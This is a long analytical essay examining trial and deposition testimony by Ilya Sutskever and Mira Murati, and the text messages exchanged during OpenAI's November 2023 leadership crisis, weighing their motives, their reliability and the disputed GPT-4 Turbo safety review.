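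Safety matters in this account because bad management puts it at risk. No report of his testimony has him calling a particular model dangerous or saying OpenAI was releasing products too fast. thezvi read the deposition as confirming that the dispute was mainly about lying and management. But Sutskever led the superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under control, and he told the court it was doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term". He therefore had more reason than most executives to think misinformation inside the company could eventually have very serious consequences.

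A less flattering explanation is that Sutskever acted because he was losing influence. During the crisis the journalist Kara Swisher reported that tensions with Altman and Brockman over "role and influence" had led Sutskever to win the board to his side. In this reading, the decisive grievance was the promotion of Jakub Pachocki, who had worked under Sutskever and was director of research by the time of the firing. Nadella told the jury that there may have been some "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But he was speculating, having just said that the directors gave him no clear answers, and the report doesn't say whom he had in mind.

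Sutskever himself provides much better evidence, because he put the Pachocki episode in the memo. He wrote that it involved Altman lying, undermining him and Murati, and "pitting Jakub against Ilya". Eddy asked him what the lie was, and he answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". When she asked whether he had perceived this as lying, his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, objected that the questions were close to harassment and threatened to end them, and he never answered.

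A chief executive who tells two colleagues incompatible things may be deliberately deceiving them, or may want to keep both happy and be putting off a choice between them. Hagey's report that Altman promised each man control over the direction of research fits either explanation. Sutskever knows first-hand what Altman said to him, which makes this one of the stronger items in the memo. But he was one of the two people competing for authority, so his account is hardly neutral.

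Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, which would date the idea to late 2022 or earlier. Pachocki was promoted in 2023, so this account weakens the claim that the promotion caused the removal. Only Sutskever's word supports the date, and a witness accused of jealousy might want to place his doubts before the promotion. But admitting that he waited a year for the right board makes him look calculating, and he had no obvious reason to invent that. Tension between Sutskever and Pachocki could also have begun well before the promotion.

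Both explanations could be true. A reader of thezvi's blog who had been through something similar compared the affair to a "cofounder breakup", in which two founders on the same board stop getting along. Sutskever may have sincerely thought that Altman's management was harming OpenAI, and been especially sure of it because it had harmed him too. The evidence supports a personal grievance as part of his motive but not as all of it, since he had doubts earlier and the other three directors had no research jobs at OpenAI to lose.

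By the time of the deposition, Sutskever seems to have become more resigned about who leads AI companies. He said that, with few exceptions, the person in charge of AGI would most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing one would be "like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard for someone like a saint to get the job. He said this was his view "right now", so he may not have held it in 2023, when, according to Hao, he thought Altman was the wrong person to have a finger on the button.

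### Why he changed sides

On the Monday after the firing, Sutskever wrote that he "deeply regrets" his part in it (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). He also signed the employees' letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned, although he sat on the board himself. He then voted for Altman's return.

Asked about this in court, he said he had feared that the instability after the firing would destroy OpenAI. "It was a Hail Mary," he said, meaning a last, desperate attempt. Ortutay and O'Brien likewise reported that he signed the letter to try to save the company.

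Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, quoting CNBC, says instead that Sutskever raised concerns about Altman in the first place because he feared that OpenAI could be "destroyed". WIRED quotes the passage more fully but doesn't give the question. Sutskever said he felt he had put his life into OpenAI, "and I simply cared for it, and I didn't want it to be destroyed". He could have had the same fear at both points. The link to his reversal is better supported, because Piedmont Exedra gives the question he was answering and the reason fits the events of that weekend.

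Sutskever seems to have been slow to grasp how bad things were. Reuters reported that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about Microsoft's offer to absorb OpenAI's staff. But he did attend a meeting where executives told the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. That weekend he also learned of a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, and he was very unhappy about the idea.

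Money is another possible motive. Molo asked Sutskever whether he had worried that Saturday about losing his equity in OpenAI, and he said he had not. Agnolucci then stopped him from saying what he thought it was worth. At the trial he valued his stake at about $7 billion, when the for-profit company was worth about $850 billion. The same share would have been worth roughly $700 million at OpenAI's November 2023 valuation of $86 billion. His actual holding then may have been quite different, since he testified that his interest grew after he left, but it was probably large enough to make the question fair.

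Sutskever had expected the staff to take Altman's firing calmly, so his vote for it doesn't prove that he was indifferent to the money. Once the company was in danger, concern for OpenAI and concern for his shares would each have led him to change sides. His denial of a financial motive can't be checked, but Hao's sources described him as distressed that OpenAI might fall apart, which agrees with what he said in court.

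thezvi takes a harsher view, that Sutskever and Murati refused to explain themselves and then "lost their nerve". This is compatible with Sutskever's account, since a person can lose his nerve because he thinks that going on will wreck the company. Sutskever did defend the firing to staff on the Friday, but he gave them no details, and by Monday he had abandoned the three directors who had acted partly on his evidence.

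Sutskever's reversal is poor evidence that he had stopped believing the charges against Altman. He said he changed sides because of what the firing was doing to OpenAI, and two and a half years later he still told a jury that Altman's conduct had been a reason to remove him.

### His view of the process

Sutskever said under oath that the process before the firing was rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". At the trial he added that the directors had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to WIRED, which doesn't report what the advice was.

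Sutskever had considered removing Altman for a year, but mostly on his own, and the four directors then had only weeks to decide together, so the process could still be rushed. Inexperience probably doesn't fully explain the rush either. The directors had exactly the votes they needed and were afraid that Altman would find out, so waiting would have been risky for more experienced directors too. D'Angelo also had years of experience running Quora.

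Sutskever's criticism of the board is harder to accept because he was one of the four directors who removed Altman. He had recommended the termination and kept the memo from the rest of the board. By blaming the board's inexperience, he can regret the result without saying much about his own decisions.

Eddy then asked questions that seemed designed to portray Toner and McCauley as distant from the company. Sutskever had not interacted with either of them often in 2023. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and he said both women came to the meetings in person "from time to time". But he declined to say that they were ignorant of OpenAI's work. He said they seemed to have some familiarity with it, but that it was hard for him to assess.

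Nadella was blunter, telling the jury that firing a chief executive without being able to give details was "amateur city". He also thought the directors should have called him beforehand because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He and Sutskever had started on different sides, but they agreed that the directors handled the firing badly.

### Toner's remark about the company's destruction

Eddy also asked whether Sutskever remembered Toner telling employees that letting OpenAI collapse would fit its mission. Sutskever remembered the remark but said she made it at a meeting between the directors and the executive team. The executives had argued that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that".

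In his published answers, Sutskever doesn't report any reasons Toner gave, but an obvious one is that the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to the company. If they had concluded that the company was working against the mission, saving it regardless of the consequences would have breached that duty. On this reading, Toner was rejecting the executives' assumption that whatever was good for the company was good for the mission, and she need not have wanted OpenAI to collapse.

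Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. His disagreement with Toner, as he described it, was about whether OpenAI faced such circumstances in November 2023.

However sound the reasoning, it was a terrible argument to make to people who had spent years building the company and were threatening to leave. The executives' strongest threat was that OpenAI would fall apart, and Toner had in effect told them that this would not necessarily change her mind. Sutskever did not remember how he had reacted. The exchange may well have made him less willing to stay on her side, but he did not say so.

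### How reliable he is

Sutskever's memory for detail was poor. Besides the departed directors, he could not recall when D'Angelo asked for screenshots, exactly what D'Angelo said, or how he had obtained the text messages between Altman and Brockman. He could not confirm the month he left OpenAI and said only that May 2024 sounded "within the range". He was much firmer about his own thinking, including how long he had considered removing Altman and his view that termination was the right action. His testimony is therefore more useful as evidence of what he believed than of the order of events or other people's exact words.

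Many of the gaps in Sutskever's testimony helped nobody in particular, though some may have been convenient for him. He often volunteered information that made him look bad, including that he had not checked what Murati told him. He also sometimes corrected Eddy's wording when agreeing would have been easier.

His stake made him one of the largest known individual shareholders in OpenAI. A verdict for Musk could have reduced its value, so he had a strong financial reason to help the company. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he knew of no promise to Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. *Musk v. Altman trial week 3* (2026), on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, judged his evidence favourable to OpenAI. His testimony about Altman's dishonesty, however, went against his financial interest, which makes it more likely that he believed what he said.

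He also has opposing interests. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, which competes with OpenAI, and one of OpenAI's lawyers described him in court as estranged from Altman and Brockman. Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, covered his departure in May 2024, after which Pachocki replaced him as chief scientist. Yet when asked why he resigned, Sutskever did not blame Altman. He said he "had a big new vision" that suited a new company better, an answer that Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* put in its headline.

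The question of who was paying Sutskever's lawyers attracted attention when the deposition came out. Agnolucci at first told him not to answer, then withdrew her objection. He had received no bills, and said it was "probably the case" that OpenAI was paying, because he didn't know who else it would be. Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors and executives in disputes about their time in office, so the arrangement, if he guessed correctly, is not very suspicious. He said that nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire these lawyers and that he had not discussed the lawsuit or the deposition with anyone there. He had last spoken to Altman ten months to a year earlier.

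The arrangement could still have affected what the public learned. Agnolucci blocked questions about the size of Sutskever's stake and cut off a question about whether Altman's conflicting statements to Sutskever and Pachocki were really lies. She could have had ordinary reasons for both, since the stake concerned his private finances and the question about lying came near the end of a seven-hour session. But a full answer to that question would have helped show whether Sutskever used "lying" to mean deliberate deception or any promise that Altman did not keep.

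## Mira Murati's complaints and testimony

Sutskever got most of the evidence in his memo against Altman from Mira Murati, so the memo's reliability depends largely on the accuracy of what she told him. In November 2023, hardly anyone outside OpenAI's leadership knew that she had given him information.

### From interim chief to source

During the crisis, Fortune (2023) described Murati as the 34-year-old technology chief who had briefly been at the center of the turmoil. Later, thezvi wrote that everyone at the time had seen her as a reluctant caretaker who was as surprised by the firing as anybody else.

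On 7 March 2024 *The New York Times* reported that Murati had played a "pivotal role" in Altman's removal. Isaac (2024), a reporter at the paper, summarised the story in a post, writing that Murati had "approached the board" with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. In the extracts that thezvi quoted, unnamed sources dated this to October. They said Murati told the directors that Altman first charmed people by telling them what they wanted to hear, then tried to undermine their credibility if they resisted or took too long to decide. They said she also told the directors that she had sent Altman a private memo about some of this.

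According to the same sources, some directors feared that Murati and Sutskever would leave OpenAI if nobody dealt with Altman's behaviour, and that other staff would follow. thezvi doubted that this fear was the main reason for the firing, because OpenAI was bound to lose other valuable people, beginning with Brockman, if it removed Altman. He thought the fear might explain the timing.

Murati replied the same evening in a message to her team, which she also posted publicly. "I never reached out to the board to give feedback about Sam," she wrote. She said individual directors had asked for her opinion, and she had given them only "feedback Sam already knew". She denied being responsible for the board's actions or supporting them, called them perplexing and said she had "fought their actions aggressively". She also accused the former board of trying to "scapegoat" her through anonymous claims.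 The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) printed her denial above its original story on the allegations, and readers had little basis for judging which account was accurate.

Murati's claim that she did not make the first approach has held up fairly well. In Hagey's account, Sutskever telephoned Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati, so Toner probably contacted Murati. Sutskever's lawyer had issued a similar denial on his behalf, according to a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that thezvi reproduced. That denial is much less credible, because Robertson and colleagues reported that Toner testified the whole process started with Sutskever reaching out.

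But Murati's message left out the most important thing she had done, which was to supply most of the screenshots in Sutskever's 52-page memo arguing for Altman's dismissal. Sutskever was a director, though perhaps by "the board" she meant the independent directors and thought of him as a colleague. Even so, employees could not have guessed her role from the message. Altman's private texts with Brockman and a secondhand story about Y Combinator are also hard to describe as feedback that he already knew. She may have given that material only to Sutskever and kept to her familiar complaints when she spoke to the other directors.

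Both Murati and the former directors had reasons to slant their accounts. Murati still worked for Altman, who thanked her publicly that week for "our strong partnership". The former directors, whom she blamed for the leak, benefited if the public learned that a senior executive had shared their concerns.

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and later founded a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Press reports on her departure, including Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart* (2024), revived the question of her role but contained no new evidence to settle it. Fortune (2024) repeated both the allegation and her denial, and noted that "either way" she had quickly returned to Altman's side. Hagey's excerpt in March 2025, and then Sutskever's deposition, established that she was the main source of the evidence.

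### What she told Altman in 2022

Altman had heard some of Murati's criticism long before the firing. Field quotes at length from an exhibit dated 30 September 2022, a list of complaints about Altman's management that Murati apparently gave him directly. She wrote it two months before the release of ChatGPT and more than thirteen months before the board dismissed him.

Much of the list is about constant changes of direction. Murati wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn". She said OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything at once and quickly. She blamed unending pressure to "change priorities and shuffle around people and projects".

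She also objected to being bypassed. She wanted Altman to bring any concerns about her work to her, writing, "I don't want to find out from others". When he went to other people first, she wrote, he missed a chance to solve the problem and undermined the company's leadership. Hagey later reported a related grievance. According to thezvi's summary, Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed.

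Murati also said that the target OpenAI's leaders mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told them "it didn't matter how we got to this number". She and Altman disagreed about the importance of the applied AI team, and she raised the idea that doing what users want was "not in the DNA of OpenAI". These complaints concern how OpenAI set its goals, and nothing that Field quotes mentions a dangerous model. They don't fully match an account of the crisis as a conflict between cautious researchers and a commercially minded chief executive.

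In a passage similar to her later testimony, Murati told Altman that she often heard him say both that OpenAI, or some person or team, was failing and that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She proposed that he "get informed" by going directly to her when he was unsure and arranging detailed reviews until he understood the situation.

The list is valuable evidence because Murati did not write it to justify a firing. It shows that she had specific complaints a year before the crisis and took them to Altman himself. But in the published passages she describes Altman as a disorganised and impatient manager and never accuses him of lying. She may have softened her criticism because she was writing to her boss. Otherwise, her opinion of his honesty must have worsened over the following year.

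This may be the private memo that *The New York Times* mentioned, or the review of Altman that Sutskever copied into his own memo, but Murati could easily have written to Altman more than once.

### The recorded deposition

Jurors watched Murati's video testimony on 6 May 2026. A Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted her central complaint that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her and others. Bloomberg Government attributed the chaos to Musk, almost certainly by mistake, because Murati had used the same word about Altman's management in 2022.

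*Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reproduced the notes Isaac posted from the trial. A lawyer asked Murati whether by autumn 2023 she had perceived that Altman was not candid, truthful or honest with her. After what Isaac called a very long pause, she answered, "not always". She then said yes when asked whether Altman had undermined her as chief technology officer, and again when asked whether he had pitted other executives against one another.

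The last two phrases closely match the opening of Sutskever's memo. The lawyer supplied them and Murati only agreed, so they are weaker evidence than the sentence about Altman telling people opposite things. Her agreement shows that she was willing to repeat under oath what she had told Sutskever in private, but since she was his main source, it doesn't independently support his memo.

Her testimony also makes her 2024 denial look worse. She had called the anonymous claims in the press misleading, but two years later she confirmed much of their substance under oath. According to Lopatto's notes in the live coverage by Robertson and colleagues, Murati said Altman told people what they wanted to hear, which the unnamed sources had described as the first step in his "playbook". In 2024, apart from who contacted whom, she had mostly disputed the suggestion that her complaints made her responsible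 for the firing.

Murati described her criticism as "completely management related". She said she had an incredibly hard job in a complex organisation, and "was asking Sam to lead, and lead with clarity", without undermining her ability to do that job. This supports the view that fear of AI did not turn her against Altman. It fits less well with Hao's report that she told staff she was not comfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI. But the two statements need not conflict, because someone who distrusts a manager may well distrust him more as the stakes rise.

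According to Reuters, Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she had worried about it "completely blowing up". According to Lopatto's notes, she also said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent.

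Murati said that after his return Altman still made decisions too slowly, or avoided them when they were controversial. She kept making the same criticisms after the board that fired him had gone, so she is unlikely to have invented them to help that board. Some of them, such as the complaint that he put off controversial decisions, also fit the milder view that Altman avoids conflict.

By the time of the trial in 2026, Murati ran a competitor to OpenAI and no longer depended on Altman, so she had less to lose by criticising him and perhaps something to gain. This makes her statement that she had wanted him to stay more convincing than it was in 2024, when she had strong reasons to say so.

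### Had the lawyers exempted GPT-4 Turbo?

Murati's most specific accusation under oath was that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review by the DSB, a review body OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Several people have now told this story, but most of them got it from her.

The earliest known written version of this complaint is in Sutskever's memo, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". "Jason" is Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021. Sutskever got every screenshot in that part of the memo from Murati, and he admitted in his deposition that he knew Altman's position on a review only secondhand. Eddy asked him whether Kwon had been "disturbed" by his discussions with Altman, which suggests that somebody had described Kwon that way, possibly in the memo. Sutskever replied only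 that he had believed Murati.

The public first learned of the dispute from Hagey in March 2025. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* summarised her account, in which Altman's claim appears in a screenshot, reportedly from Murati's Slack. The article adds that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", which could be read as Kwon defending Altman. thezvi's summary states more clearly that the head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to him. Neither summary specifies whether he told Murati this in 2023 or told Hagey later. If he told only Murati, Hagey's article may not include a second witness.

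McCauley agreed under oath that the false claim was among the reasons for the firing, but she too was relying on screenshots. Murati therefore seems to be the source for both the memo and McCauley's deposition, and no firsthand witness had told the story publicly until the jurors heard Murati's testimony.

*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest report of her testimony. After Altman told her about the legal department's view, Murati checked with Kwon. She found "misalignment" between the two men and confirmed that their accounts were "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No".

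Peters refers only to a new AI model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits *The New Yorker* with identifying it as GPT-4 Turbo. That is very probably right, because Eddy called the same episode "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever about Kwon.

Murati is a much better witness than Sutskever on this point because she had spoken to both men and could testify directly to what each told her. But as far as the published testimony shows, she was not present when Kwon or anyone else in the legal department advised Altman. Her "No" is a conclusion she drew from comparing two conversations. Kwon could have given Altman a tentative opinion that Altman took as permission, or changed his mind before Murati asked him. Another lawyer could have given the advice, but that would explain the discrepancy only if Altman cited the legal department in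 general, and the memo's heading implies that he named Kwon.

Her testimony also contradicts a more damaging version of the story. The day after the jurors watched her deposition, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned David Schizer, a Columbia law professor whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. Molo asked him to assume, among other things, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Murati had testified that the model did go through the DSB. thezvi had also written in 2025 as though it had skipped the review.

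Murati is the only named witness on this point, and her account makes her look careful. The DSB's records should show whether she is right, so a false claim would have been risky. If she is right, Altman made a false statement about a review that later took place, which would have harmed her ability to rely on him but not the safety of the released model.

Altman doesn't seem to have answered this charge. Tech Brew and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) both reported that Molo confronted him with Murati's testimony during cross-examination, but the questions and answers published in the press are about his honesty in general. Kwon's side is known only through Murati and Hagey. Kwon has since become OpenAI's chief strategy officer, so he has a strong reason not to contradict Altman in public.

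WilmerHale may have heard more. According to OpenAI, many employees cooperated with the firm's review, and the longer text of the summary that thezvi reproduced mentions interviews with executives and more than 30,000 documents. The documents could well have included the Slack exchange, and the interviews could well have included one with Kwon. OpenAI's summary does not discuss the incident.

There is good evidence that Altman told Murati the lawyers had exempted the model, and that Kwon told her something different. The evidence does not establish whether Altman knew he was misreporting the lawyers. Settling that would take the whole Slack exchange, or testimony from Kwon about what he told Altman.

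### Toner's criticism and the case for Murati

In testimony that Field quotes, Toner criticised Murati's conduct after the firing, calling her "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". Toner said Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". By Toner's account, Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and failed to see, "either willfully or not", that she was pivotal to legitimising it herself.

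Employees knew and trusted Murati, but most barely knew the independent directors. If she had told employees that she shared some of the board's concerns, they would have found it harder to dismiss the firing as the work of ill-informed outsiders. Instead, she was the first to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. Its grievances included the directors' decision to replace her as interim chief "against the best interests of the company". Probably few of the hundreds who signed after her knew how much of the directors' evidence she had supplied.

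But Toner probably overstates what Murati could have achieved. Sutskever, whom the staff also respected, defended the firing to them on the first day, but this did little to calm them. He gave no details, so a franker statement from Murati might have worked better, but she would have had to explain a decision she says she opposed. Toner also has an obvious interest in blaming the collapse on someone outside the group that planned the firing.

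The description of Murati as "passive" is hard to reconcile with her claim that she fought the board aggressively. Her text messages from that weekend, in which she hoped that Nadella would help undo the decision, suggest that she was passive only about defending the board. The messages also show that by early Monday she had told Altman that the directors had walked her through all their reasons. This weakens one possible excuse for later signing the letter, that the directors had refused to explain themselves to her.

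Murati's best defence is that complaining about a chief executive is different from asking a board to fire him. The remedies she proposed in 2022 all depended on Altman staying and managing better. By her own account, she talked to the independent directors because they asked her to, and an executive who answers a director's questions honestly is doing her job. The directors alone decided what to do with her answers. If they were counting on her to defend their decision, they should have secured her support before they acted.

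This defence is hardest to reconcile with Sutskever's statement in court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". If he described their conversations accurately, she must at least have suspected what he might do with her screenshots, even if she only listened when he raised the idea or they talked mostly about Altman's faults. Some of what she gave him, such as the story about Y Combinator, was also of little use for improving how Altman ran OpenAI.

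On balance, the evidence shows that Murati helped build the case against Altman, but not that she asked for his dismissal. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who accuses her of plotting the firing, but Toner could accept that Murati never wanted Altman gone and still object that she let her colleagues believe the directors had acted without cause. The directors shared the blame for that belief. Al-Sibai's *Trial by Fire* points out that neither Murati nor the board told the staff the reasons for the firing, and that the directors' wish to protect her as a source made it easier for her to keep quiet.

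## Text messages sent during the five days

Murati exchanged 78 text messages with Altman from early Sunday evening to Monday morning, while the directors were replacing her as interim chief executive. She also wrote to Satya Nadella and to Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Altman exchanged messages with Microsoft's executives separately. The messages were written before anyone knew how the week would end, but everyone writing them was on Altman's side that weekend, or at least said so. The independent directors appear mostly as Murati and Altman described them.

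### How the messages became public

Many of the messages became public when the court unsealed evidence in January 2026. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of the documents and described them as a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Musk accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI's leaders betray a charity, so his lawyers had reason to look for signs of Microsoft's influence. Other messages emerged at the trial in May. Lawyers for both Musk and OpenAI entered the thread between Murati and Nadella as an exhibit, so it wasn't selected by one side alone.

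The texts often only arrange a phone call. "Call when done," Nadella wrote to Altman on Saturday, and on Tuesday Altman asked him and Scott, "can we talk soon?" Some of the most important bargaining probably took place on calls like these, and the only evidence of what people said is what they later remembered.

The published times may also be misleading. Field places the best-known exchange between Altman and Murati, in which Altman learns that the directors have chosen a new chief executive, at around 2:30 on Monday morning. But according to GeekWire, Shear had the job by Sunday, and Nadella announced his offer to Altman that same night. Some exhibits in the case give times in Coordinated Universal Time, eight hours ahead of San Francisco, so the exchange may have taken place on Sunday evening. The order of messages within a thread is more reliable than their times.

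### Whether the directors wanted Altman back

Press reports that weekend said the directors had agreed in principle to resign and reinstate Altman. The texts partly support this. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, less than a day after the firing, Nadella texted Altman to arrange a conversation, and Altman replied that he was on a call with a board. Nadella answered "Good" and added that he had "one idea". Altman could have meant another company's board, but Nadella's answer suggests he took it as promising news about OpenAI.

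The following day, Altman asked Murati why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He had little reason to invent this in a private message to someone who was talking to the same directors. Murati neither confirmed nor disputed it, but answered that the directors wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it would not be her.

The directors may not have agreed among themselves. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", which probably meant a list of members for a new board. According to Hao, Sutskever was also pleading with his colleagues to reconsider. Two of the four directors were apparently looking for a way to bring Altman back, or at least to end the crisis. If Altman was hearing mainly from those two, he could easily have mistaken their view for the whole board's. The press reports were probably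 right that the directors had discussed his return, but the texts don't show that all four accepted it.

Altman told Murati that he and Nadella, like the directors, had turned down a proposal. They had told D'Angelo that his configuration "doesn't work", and Altman said they needed to start preparing for "plan b". By this account, Nadella joined one of the parties in rejecting terms, although he is often described as the mediator in Sunday's talks.

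### "Directionally very bad"

Murati was in contact with the directors while Altman waited for news. He asked her whether things looked "directionally good or bad", because Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she replied. "Sam this is very bad." Ortutay and O'Brien reported that the exchange inspired many memes during the trial. Altman asked to join the meeting, and Murati told him the board did not want him there.

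Altman then asked what would make things better. "i'm still willing to just walk away if that helps," he wrote, adding that he wasn't sure what to do if the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. The word "still" suggests that he had made the offer before. The offer is only weak evidence against the idea that he wanted to keep his job no matter what, because he was writing to an ally and Microsoft had already promised to support him whatever happened.

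Murati answered that the directors were convinced of their decision and had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". She had therefore heard their case by the time of this text. Thezvi reads Hagey's excerpt as saying that they had asked her to take over without explaining why they had fired him, which may have been true on Friday. In the messages that Field reports, Murati does not tell Altman that much of the directors' case had come from her.

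When Altman asked who the new chief executive was, Murati wrote, "New guy is rando twitch guy", referring to Shear. The appointment evidently surprised Altman, and Murati had no wish to defend it. She said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

Altman also asked Murati whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes. Earlier accounts said she planned to rehire him, but her answer implies that she had already done so, or thought she had. If she had already reversed the directors' decision to fire him, it is easier to understand why they replaced her after only two days.

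Altman then asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati thought it "wouldn't matter". She said the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi".

Murati's phrase is some of the best evidence that the directors were thinking about AGI that weekend. Hao's sources later told her that Sutskever thought Altman should not have his finger on the button for AGI, and Murati described a very similar objection during the crisis. But Murati was summarising a difficult meeting in a hurry, and her phrase doesn't explain why the directors thought Altman was the wrong person.

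Her claim that the directors didn't care whether everyone quit is less reliable. It may be an unfriendly paraphrase of Toner's argument that OpenAI's collapse could be consistent with its mission. It was wrong about Sutskever, who soon signed the letter.

Altman's question also shows that he knew about the letter before the directors received it, and that he was discussing with Murati, who became its first signatory, when to send it. The letter was therefore part of his negotiation with the board as well as a protest by his staff. The other signers' support may still have been sincere, and they had their own reasons for signing, including money.

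### What Murati told Microsoft

According to GeekWire, the directors told Murati of their decision on Thursday night, and on Friday she broke the news to Microsoft, calling Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". His description supports her later claim that she had not wanted the firing, and he had no obvious reason to protect her reputation at that point. But she might also have sounded that way because she had discovered what her complaints had led to.

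Murati wrote most of the messages in her text thread with Nadella. In one, she told him that she was "not putting [her] name on this". Field thinks she meant the statement of Sunday 19 November, in which the directors said they stood by the firing. If so, either somebody had asked Murati to endorse it, or she worried that people would assume she had. Her refusal fits Toner's complaint that Murati gave the board no support, but it also shows that she took a clear position in private before the outcome was known.

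Early on Monday, Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" he asked, which suggests that Microsoft had heard this before. She said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed "our petition". But his signature still left three directors against one, and the three held out until late on Tuesday.

Later that morning, Murati asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the team. "It's very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon," she wrote, meaning Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hundreds of employees were threatening to move to Microsoft together, but she evidently did not count on all of them going there.

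An email from Scott shows what Microsoft's leaders believed caused the firing. Early on Sunday morning, he told Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, that Sutskever and Altman had been "increasingly at odds" about a number of things. Internal Tech Emails' *The fate of civilization is at stake* (2026) prints the email's opening under a heading about the real reason the board fired Altman, but Scott described his explanation only as "our best understanding".

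Scott was not in a position to know the directors' reasons, and Nadella testified that the board never gave him a specific explanation. But the email shows that Microsoft's top executives had heard the theory of a personal quarrel within two days. When Nadella told jurors in 2026 that "jealousies" might have played a part, he may have been repeating what his colleagues had assumed that weekend rather than anything he had learned since.

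### How real the Microsoft alternative was

At 8:25 on Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and most senior lawyer. Smith's team had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc., short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence, and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund the company and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Altman replied "kk".

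Microsoft announced its offer only after the talks had failed on Sunday, which made it look like a response to Shear's appointment. Smith's message shows that the lawyers had done the legal work for it a day earlier, so Altman already had an alternative while he was negotiating his return with the directors.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares. Even the lower figure was almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup* (Hemmadi, 2026) explains that the three men were discussing OpenAI's finances because Nadella had offered to hire any employee who wanted to come.

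The difference between Lightcap's two figures puts Sutskever's stake at $4 billion. Working backwards from the value Sutskever gave at the trial gives only about $700 million, but Lightcap's figure is better evidence because it dates from the week itself. The larger figure makes Sutskever's denial that he was worried about his equity harder to accept, but doesn't disprove it. Siegler, a technology writer, doubted that Microsoft would have paid Sutskever at all, given his part in the firing.

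Lightcap worked for OpenAI and had reason to want his colleagues paid in full, so his estimate alone doesn't show that Microsoft would have spent the money. Nadella's testimony makes it more credible. He confirmed the figure of roughly $25 billion in his deposition, and *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at the trial he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. A signed offer or a decision by Microsoft's board would be stronger evidence.

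On Monday, the press treated the move to Microsoft as complete. Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman "now work for Microsoft". In a statement that Microsoft (2023) published on Tuesday night, Altman also said he had "decided to join msft on sun evening". In private, he had called the alternative "plan b", and by Tuesday he was discussing a new OpenAI board with Nadella.

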